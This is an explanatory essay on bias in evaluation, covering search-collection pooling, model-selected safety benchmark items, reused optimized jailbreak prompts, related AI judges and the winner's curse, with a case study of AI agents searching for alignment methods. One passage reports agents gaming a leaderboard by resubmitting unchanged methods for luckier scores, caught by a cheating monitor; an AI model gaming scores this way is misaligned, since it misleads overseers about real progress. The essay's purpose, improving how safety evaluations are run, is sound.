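N is the best of the three systems but comes last. If N had contributed to the pool, assessors would have judged documents 4 and 5, and N would have come first. Voorhees calls a collection fair if it has no bias against the systems that helped build it, and reusable if it is also fair to other systems. This collection is fair to P and Q but not to N, so it is not reusable.

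Some researchers delete unjudged documents from a system's results before scoring. N would then have only document 1 left and get a precision of 100%, even if documents 4 and 5 were useless. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues warn in *Corpus Subsampling* that both ways of handling unjudged documents often give scores that are considerably too low or too high.

### The leave-out test

Researchers can estimate how much a newcomer would lose by pretending that one of the contributing systems is new. Justin Zobel introduced this test in 1998, and Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, call it "leave out uniques":

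1. Score a contributing system with the full set of judgments.
2. Find the relevant documents that only this system added to the pool.
3. Remove them from the judgments, so that they count as non-relevant.
4. Score the system again, and note how far its score and rank fall.
5. Repeat for every contributing system and average the drops.

If N had been in the pool with P and Q, the test would remove documents 4 and 5, and N's precision would fall from 3/3 to 1/3. A drop that large would be a sign to later users that the collection can't evaluate new systems like N.

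### What the tests found in search collections

*Measuring the Reusability of Test Collections* (Carterette, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2010) reports Zobel's finding that pooling could miss up to half of the relevant documents in the early TREC collections, but that this had no serious effect on the order of systems. Recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, therefore looked too high. Buckley and colleagues report that the average drop in score was 0.5% for one collection and 2.2% for another. A change of assessors or topics can shift scores by as much. When Zobel simulated shallower pools, quality fell substantially if systems contributed only their top 10 results, but not if they contributed their top 50.

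Buckley and colleagues then found a collection that failed the test. AQUAINT contains about a million news articles, and its pool combined the top 55 results from each of 50 runs. One run of average quality, from the company Sabir Research, was unusual because it built its queries from the words of documents that assessors had found relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, including 405 relevant ones that no other run had contributed. Without those 405, its score fell by 23%. The next largest drop was 12%, and no other run lost more than 8%.

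The cause was that most search systems put documents containing the words of the topic's title near the top, and a large collection has enough such documents to fill the pool. Assessors then never see the relevant documents that use other words. On the same 50 topics, an average title word appeared in 72% of the known relevant documents in AQUAINT but only 59% of those in the older collection, which was half the size. The pool therefore has to get deeper as the collection grows, and for TREC's collections of 25 million web pages it would have had to be deeper than anyone could afford to have judged.

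Search systems based on neural networks raised the same concern, because they can match a query to a document that shares none of its words. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, simulated pools with and without them, using runs from TREC 2019. They built one kind of pool from half of the traditional systems and the other from half of the neural ones, and repeated each 10 times with different random halves. They then ranked the systems outside each pool and compared the result with the ranking based on all the judgments. The average Kendall's tau was:

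| Task and measure | Traditional pool | Neural pool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, nDCG | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Documents, rank of first relevant result | −0.19 | 0.84 |
| Passages, nDCG | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Passages, rank of first relevant result | 0.00 | 0.88 |

A tau of −0.19 means that about 60% of pairs were in the wrong order. The traditional pools tended to underrate neural systems, but part of the difference may come from the size of the pools, because only 11 of the 38 document runs were traditional. The traditional pools were also somewhat worse at ranking other traditional systems, which bias against neural systems cannot explain.

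Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested a real collection from 1999 instead of a simulated one. They ran three neural systems and two traditional ones on it. They then pooled the top 50 results from each of these runs and from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. Assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found only 158 relevant. Adding the new judgments barely changed the ranking of the 134 runs. Tau between the rankings by average precision before and after was 0.993, so only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs changed order.

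The two studies agree once we account for the depth of their pools. The 1999 pool took the top 100 results of 71 varied runs, including some in which people searched by hand, while the 2019 pools took only the top 10. Zobel had already found that depth 10 was too shallow. The three neural systems were also mediocre, ranking 52nd, 85th and 96th under the original judgments, and a better one might have found more unjudged relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues think any system is unlikely to be badly underrated, because it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above the known ones on many topics.

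Averages over topics can also hide large changes. On one topic, assessors found four relevant documents beyond the 28 already known, and one neural system rose 53 places.

### Why leaving out one run is not enough

Suppose N's team had also submitted N2, a variant with the same top three results. Leaving out N alone would change nothing, because N2 would still contribute documents 4 and 5. The test would not reveal that a newcomer like N would lose two-thirds of its score, so researchers have to leave out both runs.

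Hashemi, Clarke and colleagues, in *On the Reusability of Open Test Collections*, compared building a test without one run to building it without any of a team's runs. They used a TREC task in which systems recommended places to visit. Fourteen teams had submitted 25 runs, and assessors judged the top five results of each run. Leaving out one run at a time lowered scores by an average of 42%, and tau with the official ranking was 0.62. Leaving out all of a team's runs lowered scores by 78%, and tau was 0.39.

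Even leaving out a whole team can understate the bias if other teams built similar systems. Buckley and colleagues saw this in a 2005 collection of web pages, where the average drop was only 3.9%. Almost all the runs relied on title words, so other teams' runs had usually found the same documents. A leave-out test cannot measure what a run as unusual as Sabir's would lose unless the pool includes such a run.

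### Many near-copies of one system

Even if every document is judged, a team that submits many variants of one system can dominate swap rates and discriminative power, because these measures are computed over pairs of systems and the team's variants appear in many of the pairs.

Suppose an evaluation compares five methods, and each of the ten pairs has a swap rate of 10%. One team then adds five more settings of its method, all exactly as good as the original. There are now 45 pairs, 15 of which compare two variants of the same method. Those 15 pairs swap 50% of the time if a coin toss settles ties, because neither variant is better. The other 30 pairs still swap 10% of the time, so the average swap rate rises from 10% to 23%, even though the items and the scorer haven't changed.

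Adding the five variants can raise or lower discriminative power. If the evaluation separates the other four methods from each other but not from the team's method, discriminative power falls from 60% (6 of 10 pairs) to 13% (6 of 45). If it separates the team's method from the other four but not those four from each other, discriminative power rises from 40% to 53%.

These figures come from arithmetic on assumed swap rates and test results, not from an experiment. The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. Comparing each of six near-identical variants with each of four other methods gives 24 pairs, but a chance selection of items that favors one variant tends to favor all six, so the 24 results are closer to four independent comparisons.

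A family of models can also dominate other counts of pairs. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, compared models' order on a full set of exam questions with their order on a filtered subset. Among 75 models, no pair had a clearly established reversal. After Li added 79 descendants of the models used to build the filter, 36 pairs did, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta.

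The simplest remedy is to keep one system per family. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, kept one model for each combination of developer and model family, the one whose accuracy was closest to the median. A team choosing between six settings of one method should instead keep all six and report the swap rate for their 15 pairs separately.

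### Prompts kept because a model failed them

Safety benchmarks don't have the problem of unjudged documents if the scorer grades every new response, but bias still enters when their builders use models to choose the items. A model that helps builders find hard prompts adds its own failures to the test, so the selection penalizes it. Pooling instead favors the search systems that contribute to it, because they add documents that they will get credit for.

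Methods A and B show how strong this can be. On 1,000 candidate prompts, A fails 120 and B fails 80, and both fail the same 40. The table shows what happens if the builders keep only certain prompts and reuse the stored responses:

| Prompts kept | Number | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Those that A failed | 120 | 100% | 33% |
| Those that B failed | 80 | 50% | 100% |
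| Those that A or B failed | 160 | 75% | 50% |

If the builders use B to find hard prompts, B looks twice as bad as A, although it is the better method. If they use both methods, the test ranks A and B correctly but can still misrank a third method. A third method that fails 80 of the 1,000 candidates, as B does, is equally safe. But it would fail fewer than 80 of the 160 kept prompts, and so look safer than B, unless every prompt it failed was one that A or B also failed.

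In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on four tests of language understanding. They filtered the tests with each of 18 models in turn, training simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the items and removing the items that most of the classifiers got right. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed with the filtering model, and scores fell furthest for models fine-tuned from the same base as that model. Some of the reordering was probably noise, because scores on the filtered sets were close together.

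Other builders use a panel of models and keep the items that fewer than half of them solve. With eight models, an item stays if at most three solve it. One model's result affects whether an item stays only when exactly three of the other seven solve it. The item is then kept if the model fails it and dropped if the model solves it. Li proves that this effect can never raise the model's own score on the remaining items, as long as the benchmark scores the same answers that were used to select them.

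Li measured the penalty by drawing random panels from stored results. On a coding benchmark, the penalty for voting was 4.07 percentage points with eight models on the panel and 0.39 with 96. On a benchmark of exam questions, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. When Li scored the models on the same coding tasks in a different prompt format, about a third of the penalty remained, although those answers had played no part in the selection. When four of the eight voting models came from one family, other models in that family also scored about 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel.

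These measurements come from tests of ability, not safety. Li's proof applies to any pass/fail item, so it covers safety benchmarks that reuse the stored responses, though the size of the penalty may differ. If the models answer the prompts again, the direction of the effect is also uncertain.

A small penalty can still decide a close comparison. Zheng and Yang selected items from five benchmarks to reduce differences in how hard each item was for different model families. The new rankings agreed closely with the originals (tau between 0.90 and 0.95). But on four of the five benchmarks, among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random selections of the same length and similar content. No family gained on every benchmark, so the effect of a selection on a given family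 is hard to predict.

When alignment methods share a base model, the bias in a test depends on which model the builders used to choose the prompts. If they kept prompts that the base model failed before alignment training, every method starts with a similar disadvantage. Some bias may remain, because a method that changes the base model only slightly will probably keep more of its weaknesses than one that changes it a lot. If the builders used a model already trained with method A, the prompts put A at a particular disadvantage. New methods are often tested on prompts that older ones failed, which makes progress look faster than it is.

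Selection can also increase disagreement between scorers. Phang and colleagues found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed. Similarly, when Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared safety benchmarks, their five scorers agreed less on responses to prompts that builders had selected for toxicity than on responses to specific, answerable requests. Results on a filtered benchmark may therefore depend more on the choice of scorer.

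### Attack prompts optimized on one model

Some safety tests use attack prompts that a program has optimized. The program keeps rewriting a harmful request until a particular model complies. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers may save the successful prompts and reuse them on other models.

Suppose the program tries up to 20 versions of each request on A's model, and each version has a 5% chance of working. The program then finds a successful version for 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of the requests. The researchers give these saved prompts to B's model, which is equally easy to attack. If a prompt's success on A's model is unrelated to its success on B's, B's model fails on only about 5% of them. The 59-point gap comes entirely from searching on A's model.

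In practice, two models trained from the same base probably share many weaknesses, so the gap would be smaller. Phang's and Li's results suggest that reused prompts work better on close relatives of the original model, but neither study tested optimized attacks. If those attacks also work better on close relatives, a method that stays close to A would look worse than an equally vulnerable method that moves further away.

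Running the same search separately on each method removes this bias. Both methods would then fail on about 64% of requests. This takes 20 attempts per request for every method instead of one. Even with equal effort, an attack tuned to A's weaknesses can be less effective on B, so it is better to use several kinds of attack.

### AI judges related to the models they grade

An AI judge from the same company or family as a model it grades may share that model's blind spots. A model usually refuses a request it recognizes as harmful, so many of its failures are on requests it didn't recognize as harmful. A related judge may not recognize them either.

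To see the effect, suppose judges miss 40% of the failures of related models and 20% of the failures of others. Models F, G and H each fail on 10% of items. One judge is related to F and another to G:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge related to F | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Judge related to G | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Average of both judges | 7% | 7% | 8% |

Averaging the two judges' scores treats F and G equally, but H still looks less safe because no judge on the panel is related to it. H is in the same position as a search system that didn't contribute to the pool.

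The miss rates in this example are assumed. *MultiBreak* found that judges' accuracy depended on the model they graded, but either kinship or writing style could cause that. To look for favoritism, researchers can have judges from two families grade models from both, as in the table. If each judge finds fewer failures in its own family than the other judge does, kinship is a likely explanation. Researchers still need human labels to tell whether each judge is too lenient with its own family or too harsh on the other.

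When all the methods start from the same base model, a judge related to that base is related to all of them, so most of the bias should cancel out. It won't cancel if one method was trained with the judge's verdicts as feedback, because that method may have learned the judge's mistakes. Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, warn of the same cycle in search, where developers train systems on AI relevance judgments and then test them on more AI judgments.

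### Leave-one-family-out checks

A benchmark builder who recorded which models' failures led to each item can adapt the leave-out test to safety:

1. For each model family, remove the items that are in the benchmark only because that family failed them.
2. Rank all the models again on the remaining items.
3. Compare the family's new rank with its old one.
4. Remove the same number of random items many times, to see how much the rank would change by chance.

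The check needs no new responses. It simulates a family that played no part in selecting the prompts. In the benchmark of 160 prompts that A or B failed, 80 are included only because A failed them. Removing those 80 lowers A's failure rate from 75% to 50% and raises B's from 50% to 100%. A new family as unsafe as A would therefore look much safer than B, so the benchmark can't evaluate newcomers fairly. The check doesn't correct the original ranking of A and B, which was right.

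Test builders can get a fairer ranking by choosing items with one group of models and scoring only the others. Zheng and Yang split developers into two halves, chose items with one half's models and scored the other's, then swapped the halves. Because the two halves face different items, a model in one can't be compared directly with a model in the other. Li points out that a model can also have relatives from other developers, which may end up in the half that chose the items.

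Another option is to keep a random sample of the easy prompts and give them extra weight. Suppose builders keep the 80 prompts that B failed and a random tenth of the other 920, and count each of those 92 prompts ten times. On average, the estimated failure rates are again 12% and 8%. But the estimate of the gap on all 1,000 candidates has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with about 2.4 for a plain random sample of 172 prompts, so in this example the builders would do better not to filter.

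### Fresh items for each new method

Builders can also let every new method contribute items, just as a new search system can add its results to the pool. Suppose ten methods have each contributed 20 prompts, and an eleventh adds 20 more, found with the same effort. The new method must answer all 220 prompts, and the ten older methods must each answer the 20 new ones. That takes 420 responses, compared with 200 if the new method had added no prompts. All the older scores change, and nobody can update them if the older models are no longer available.

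Equal effort matters because the easiest failures to find may all come from one model. Voorhees describes this problem in a method that sends assessors to whichever search system is producing the most relevant documents. On one topic, a single system's run supplied a third of the relevant documents in the judged set, crowding out relevant documents from other runs. She concludes that the goal is an unbiased set of relevant documents, not the largest one. Red-teamers, the people who try to make a model misbehave, could make the same mistake by concentrating on the model that breaks most easily.

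For the COVID-19 collection, TREC scored each round of runs only on documents that nobody had judged for that topic in earlier rounds. This kept teams from raising their scores by tuning systems to old judgments, but the scores were less stable because each round used only its own judgments. A safety benchmark could similarly score each round of methods only on new prompts.

Having an AI judge grade only the new method saves money but can distort that method's rank. In a search evaluation, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to fill in the missing judgments for one system and kept human judgments for the rest. GPT-3.5 agreed poorly with the human assessors, and the system's rank shifted considerably. When GPT-3.5 rejudged the documents of every system, the ranking was close to the human one, probably because a judge's leniency cancels out only if the same judge grades every system.

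### Testing reusability during construction

Leave-out tests need a large set of existing judgments. In *Reusable Test Collections Through Experimental Design*, Carterette, Kanoulas and colleagues propose collecting the evidence while assessors are still working. With six teams, for example, two contribute nothing to the pool for each topic. There are 15 possible pairs, so the design uses blocks of 15 topics, and in each block every team contributes to ten topics and sits out five. Researchers then check whether systems that differ significantly on the topics they contributed to also differ significantly on the topics they sat out.

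Safety researchers could do the same with six model families. For each scenario, they would search for successful attacks on four families and test all six on those attacks. In a benchmark of 300 scenarios, each family would be left out of the search for 100. But any two families would be left out together for only 20, far too few to compare two similar methods. Some results will also differ by chance because the two sets contain different scenarios. Researchers could therefore use this design to detect a large bias across many pairs, but not to confirm the order of one close pair.

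An easier step is to publish how the items were chosen. Li recommends naming the models on the panel and their families, stating the selection rule and how it treats ties, and keeping every model's result on every candidate item. The rejected items matter as much as the ones in the benchmark, because without them nobody can repeat the selection with a different panel.

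## What happens when many methods are tried on the same small benchmark?

When a researcher tries many methods on one benchmark and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high, because luck helps decide which method wins. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is a selection bias, like the bias introduced by using models to choose a test's items. The problem is growing because AI agents can now try well over a hundred methods in two days.

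### Luck in the top score

Suppose 150 methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the luckiest of 150 scores is on average 2.65 standard errors above the true value. The winner will therefore look about 8 points better than it is, and 8 points better than 149 methods that are just as good. The bias depends on the number of methods:

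| Methods tried | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | With a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

Only errors that differ between methods contribute to this bias, and close variants of one method have much of their error in common. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the bias for 150 variants would fall from 8 points to about 5.6.

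Real methods also differ in quality, which makes the bias smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the average overstatement as

(1 − *h*²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the number in the table's middle column. If true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points and the standard error is still 3, σ is 5 and *h*² is 16/25, or 0.64. The best of 150 methods then looks 13.2 points better than the average method and is really 8.5 points better, so its score is 4.8 points too high. Four times as many items would cut the overstatement to 1.4 points.

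*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that researchers define the winner's curse in several ways. In this example, the winner's score is 4.8 points above its own true value but only 2.6 points above the true value of the best method, which may not be the winner. Anyone who plans to use the winner needs the first figure. Correcting for false positives across pairs can show whether the winner's lead is more than luck, but it doesn't reduce the lead.

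Uneven testing adds to the problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a study of Pennsylvania schools in which six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, because averages over few pupils vary more. Methods tested on fewer items or with fewer training runs will similarly be overrepresented at the top and bottom of a leaderboard. If a scorer is biased toward some methods, the winner is also likely to be one of them.

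### When each method builds on earlier scores

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody sees a score before designing the next method. In practice, researchers look at the scores and build on whatever worked. This is called adaptive reuse, and it can inflate scores much faster than picking the best method from a fixed list.

Suppose a developer tests 20 changes to a training recipe, none of which has any real effect on safety. Each change moves the measured score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the developer applies each change separately to the original recipe and reports the best result, the apparent gain averages 2.8 points. If the developer instead keeps every change that raises the score and tests the next one on top of those already kept, the apparent gain averages about 12 points, assuming the effects are additive. On fresh items, both gains would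 average zero.

Hu and Tang measured how much scores are inflated by repeated selection on the same items. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. In each round, a model wrote four new versions and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. The scores were most misleading when the starting instruction already worked well and left little to gain. In those runs, scores on 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

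Other evidence is more reassuring. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, often over hundreds of attempts, and found almost no overfitting when the agents saw only scores. They also cite Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two heavily reused image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones mostly carried over, so the models ranked in largely the same order despite years of reuse.

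The size of the test sets probably explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents at least 5,000 validation items per classification task, about 25 times as many as in a typical small safety benchmark. Their agents did overfit badly when they could read the validation items and were told to maximize the score by any means.

### A search through 1,601 alignment methods

The largest test of this kind in alignment is reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the leaderboard and the other agents' findings, propose a method,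 train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and send the result to a separate evaluator. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks, which averaged about 200 test examples each. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's rate of safe behavior and 100% that it closes. Raising the rate from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half of the 40-point gap. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve the model on one benchmark gets zero overall.

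The setup reused the benchmarks adaptively by design. The agents never saw the test items, but the evaluator returned a separate score for each benchmark, and every agent could copy the current leader's code.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best result for each failure is too high because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy scores. They don't estimate by how much, but it can be roughly calculated. A safe rate of 80% on a 200-item benchmark has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is 7.1% of the 40-point headroom. Averaging over four such benchmarks reduces the error to about 3.5% of the headroom. If 150 methods all truly closed half the headroom, the best would appear to close about 59%. Real differences between the methods would reduce this bias, while variation between training runs would add to it.

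A bias of that size can't explain the largest effects. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best automated method closed 85% of the headroom on deception, compared with 20% for the best idea from experienced human researchers. The bias matters more for sycophancy, where the best method closed only 26%. The comparison with humans is also uneven because the researchers submitted only about four ideas per failure. Luck raises the top score among four equally good ideas by about one standard error, compared with 2.65 among 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans had no chance to refine their ideas after seeing a score.

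### Buying more lottery tickets

A second AI system checked the agents' work for signs of cheating and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. Chen and colleagues selected none of the 39 as a final method.

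The agent was right about the lottery. If chance in sampling and grading gives each score a standard error of 3 points, the best of ten submissions of the same method will be about 4.6 points too high on average. This happens because the leaderboard keeps only the highest score. If it averaged all scores of the same method, resubmitting would make the ranking more accurate and give agents no advantage.

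Removing flagged repeats doesn't stop a method from ranking first by luck, however. An agent that slightly changes a learning rate and retrains gets a new score with new random error, and no monitor would call that cheating. The more independent the errors of 150 honest variants are, the larger the bias from choosing the highest-scoring one.

### What the capability check let through

Safety training can make a model less useful, so Chen and colleagues also tested every trained model's general ability on 300 knowledge questions from MMLU, 200 math problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The evaluator rejected a method only if the method's 95% confidence interval on one of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

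The IFEval score fell for all ten final methods. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points for the methods targeting five of the failures (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination). Every drop passed because, with 200 items, the intervals overlap unless the drop exceeds roughly 11 to 13 points. A 10-point drop in math after training against reward hacking also passed.

Requiring two intervals not to overlap is a weak way to detect a difference, especially when both models answer the same prompts. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing the models item by item with McNemar's test instead. Suppose the untrained and trained models get different results on 40 of the 200 prompts, and the untrained model does better on 30 of those. The overlap rule would miss this 10-point drop, but McNemar's exact test gives it a p-value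 of about 0.2%.

Instruction-following dropped in all ten results, which is also evidence that training affected it. If training had no effect, all ten would drop only about once in 1,000 tries. The results aren't fully independent, because the final methods started from only five different models and were tested on the same prompts. But even five independent results would all drop by chance only about 3% of the time.

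The true losses may be somewhat larger than the measured ones, because a method can also pass the check by luck. With a threshold of 12 points, a method whose true loss is 14 points would still pass about a quarter of the time, and in a search through 150 methods, many have the chance to pass this way.

### Showing that a method does no harm

Failing to detect harm does not show that there is none because, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) explains, a test that fails to reject "no difference" cannot establish that two things are equal. Small tests can miss even large differences. With only 50 IFEval prompts, the overlap rule would miss drops of up to about 26 points, so a developer could make the check easier to pass by using fewer prompts.

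A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new method:

1. Before testing, choose a margin, which is the largest loss that would be acceptable, such as 5 points.
2. Test both models on the same items and calculate the average drop and its paired standard error.
3. Add 1.645 standard errors to the drop. This gives an upper limit for the true drop at 95% confidence.
4. Accept the method only if the upper limit is below the margin.

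In the example with 40 differing prompts, the drop is 10 points and the standard error is 3.1, so the upper limit on the drop is about 15 points. The method fails at any margin below that. With few prompts, the test also often fails harmless methods. If two equally capable models differ on 20% of 200 prompts, the new one passes a 5-point margin slightly less than half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time, the test needs about 500 prompts, or about 3,100 if the margin is 2 points.

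*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) found the same shortage of items in evaluations of compressed models. Developers who shrink a model to make it cheaper to run often claim "negligible degradation" because its average accuracy changes only slightly. In one case, confirming that two methods were within 2 points of each other would have taken 2,730 items, nearly three times as many as the evaluators had run.

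Equivalence tests are the two-sided version and also rule out a gain larger than the margin. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used one with a margin of 5 points to check for lost abilities after preference training with eight seeds. One task narrowly failed because, although its average loss was small, its interval reached down to −5.31 points, so the test could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

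If nobody chose a margin in advance, researchers can publish the smallest margin the data would support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does. In the IFEval example, that would be "a loss of at most 15 points", and readers could judge whether that loss is acceptable. Researchers can use the same test to check claims that a cheap alignment method is as safe as an expensive one.

Chen and colleagues say that their check rules out a collapse in ability but does not show that ability is unchanged, and that the final methods "largely" preserve it. An earlier blog version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, left out "largely" when it described the main results. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities", which the IFEval results don't support.

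### What the safeguards establish

The study had three further safeguards, which are more convincing about the winners than about the rest of the leaderboard.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Nobody had used the hidden scores to choose these methods, so luck on the scored benchmarks could not have raised them. This is good evidence that the top methods work. They then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further tests, which makes that method's hidden score slightly too high. Among three equally good methods, for example, the highest score is on average 0.85 standard errors too high.

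The second safeguard was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior over several turns and a judge scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri scores to select anything, so these scores are free of the winner's curse. The final methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, and any bias it has as a judge toward a style of response would still affect the scores.

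The improvements also held when the final methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This required new training runs, so the gains can't be due to one lucky seed or a quirk of one small model. But only one method per failure was tested this way, so the results don't show how the other methods rank.

One experiment does address the order. For two failures, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits of each. Lower scores are safer:

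| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard separated poor methods from decent ones, but it did not reliably show which decent method was best. On deception, the winner's score was 0.2 points worse than the middle method's, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 better to 1.1 worse. The method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score, yet it made the model significantly more deceptive than it was without training.

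Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative past a certain point, that small models may have reached their limit, or that progress may continue too slowly to show up in four methods. Selection bias is another possible reason, because any part of the winner's benchmark lead that came from luck will vanish in a new test. Auditing 20 methods from the upper half of one leaderboard would show whether their order reflects real differences between them.

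Comparisons between whole searches need repeats too. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup, such as the shared forum, the best sycophancy score changed by 6 to 9 points. But repeats of the same setup differed by more than that, so they call the results suggestive.

### Rescoring the finalists

The most direct cure for the winner's curse is to test the leading methods again with everything redrawn:

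1. Before the search begins, set aside items that no one will use during it.
2. When the search ends, choose a few finalists, say the top five.
3. Train each finalist again with several new seeds, because its original model may have come from a lucky run.
4. Score the new models and the baseline on the reserved items.
5. Publish these scores instead of the ones from the search, even if the original leader does badly.

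In the earlier example, the winner among 150 methods scored 13.2 points above average. On fresh items and seeds, its expected lead would be 8.5 points. If the fresh scores are also used to choose among the finalists, the winner's score is again biased upward, but by less, at most 1.16 standard errors for five finalists. Testing only the final winner on a second reserved set would remove this bias too.

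Training five finalists five times each would add fairly little training time to a search like Chen and colleagues'. It would take 12.5 hours per failure, compared with 75 hours to train about 150 methods at half an hour each.

The reserved set has to be large enough to confirm small gains. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items, which took a tenth of the resources used by the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, but 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains. They estimate that confirming gains of a few points takes a few hundred items.

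Some loops also checked improvements during the search. At each step, they chose a candidate on half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, these loops ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted any apparent improvement, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting a tiny set leaves less information for each decision, so it seems better to search with all the items and confirm at the end with new ones.

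Without fresh items, researchers can at least shrink the winner's lead by multiplying it by *h*². In the example, 13.2 × 0.64 gives roughly the correct 8.5 points. This works on average for methods designed in advance, but it can't correct for the luck that builds up when each new method is based on the last winner.

### Leaderboards that reveal less

Another approach is to limit what developers learn from each test. *The Ladder* (Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that publishes a new score only if a submission beats the current best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so small lucky gains don't change the published score and teach the developer little about the test items. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that researchers only need to know whether they have beaten the previous best.

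Bertran and colleagues tried an even stricter version, in which agents learned only whether each model was a new best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores.

Limiting feedback to yes or no answers also gives a mathematical guarantee, because a short string of such answers can reveal only so much about the test items. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 items, the seventh leader's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy, at 95% confidence for all seven leaders together. This margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, so with 200 items it is 23.5 points, which is too wide to be useful for comparing methods. The actual error would usually be much smaller than this worst case, but limited feedback alone isn't enough protection for a small benchmark.

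Search researchers have used simpler rules. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, describe a public leaderboard that limits how often each team may submit and makes every submission public, so others can see who is trying repeatedly. Each document-ranking run must also cover 45 queries that don't count toward its public score, and the organizers check whether the private results agree with the public ones. Craswell and colleagues consider a yearly TREC round safer, because it uses new topics each time and teams get only one chance to submit. They consider a reusable collection that people can test on privately without limit the riskiest option, and most safety benchmarks work this way today.

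When Craswell and colleagues resampled the 5,793 public queries 1,000 times, the top document-ranking system stayed first in 91% of samples. They caution that a leaderboard can be stable under resampling and still be overfitted, since every resample draws on the same queries that teams have been tuning against. Only the private queries can show overfitting, and 45 are enough to detect a large gap but not one of a few points.

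## Does a stable order on one benchmark hold on another?

A benchmark with thousands of items, many scorers and ten training runs per method can still rank methods differently from another safety benchmark. Repeating a test of blunt harmful requests doesn't show which method makes models better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in a web page, or which makes them less likely to flatter users.

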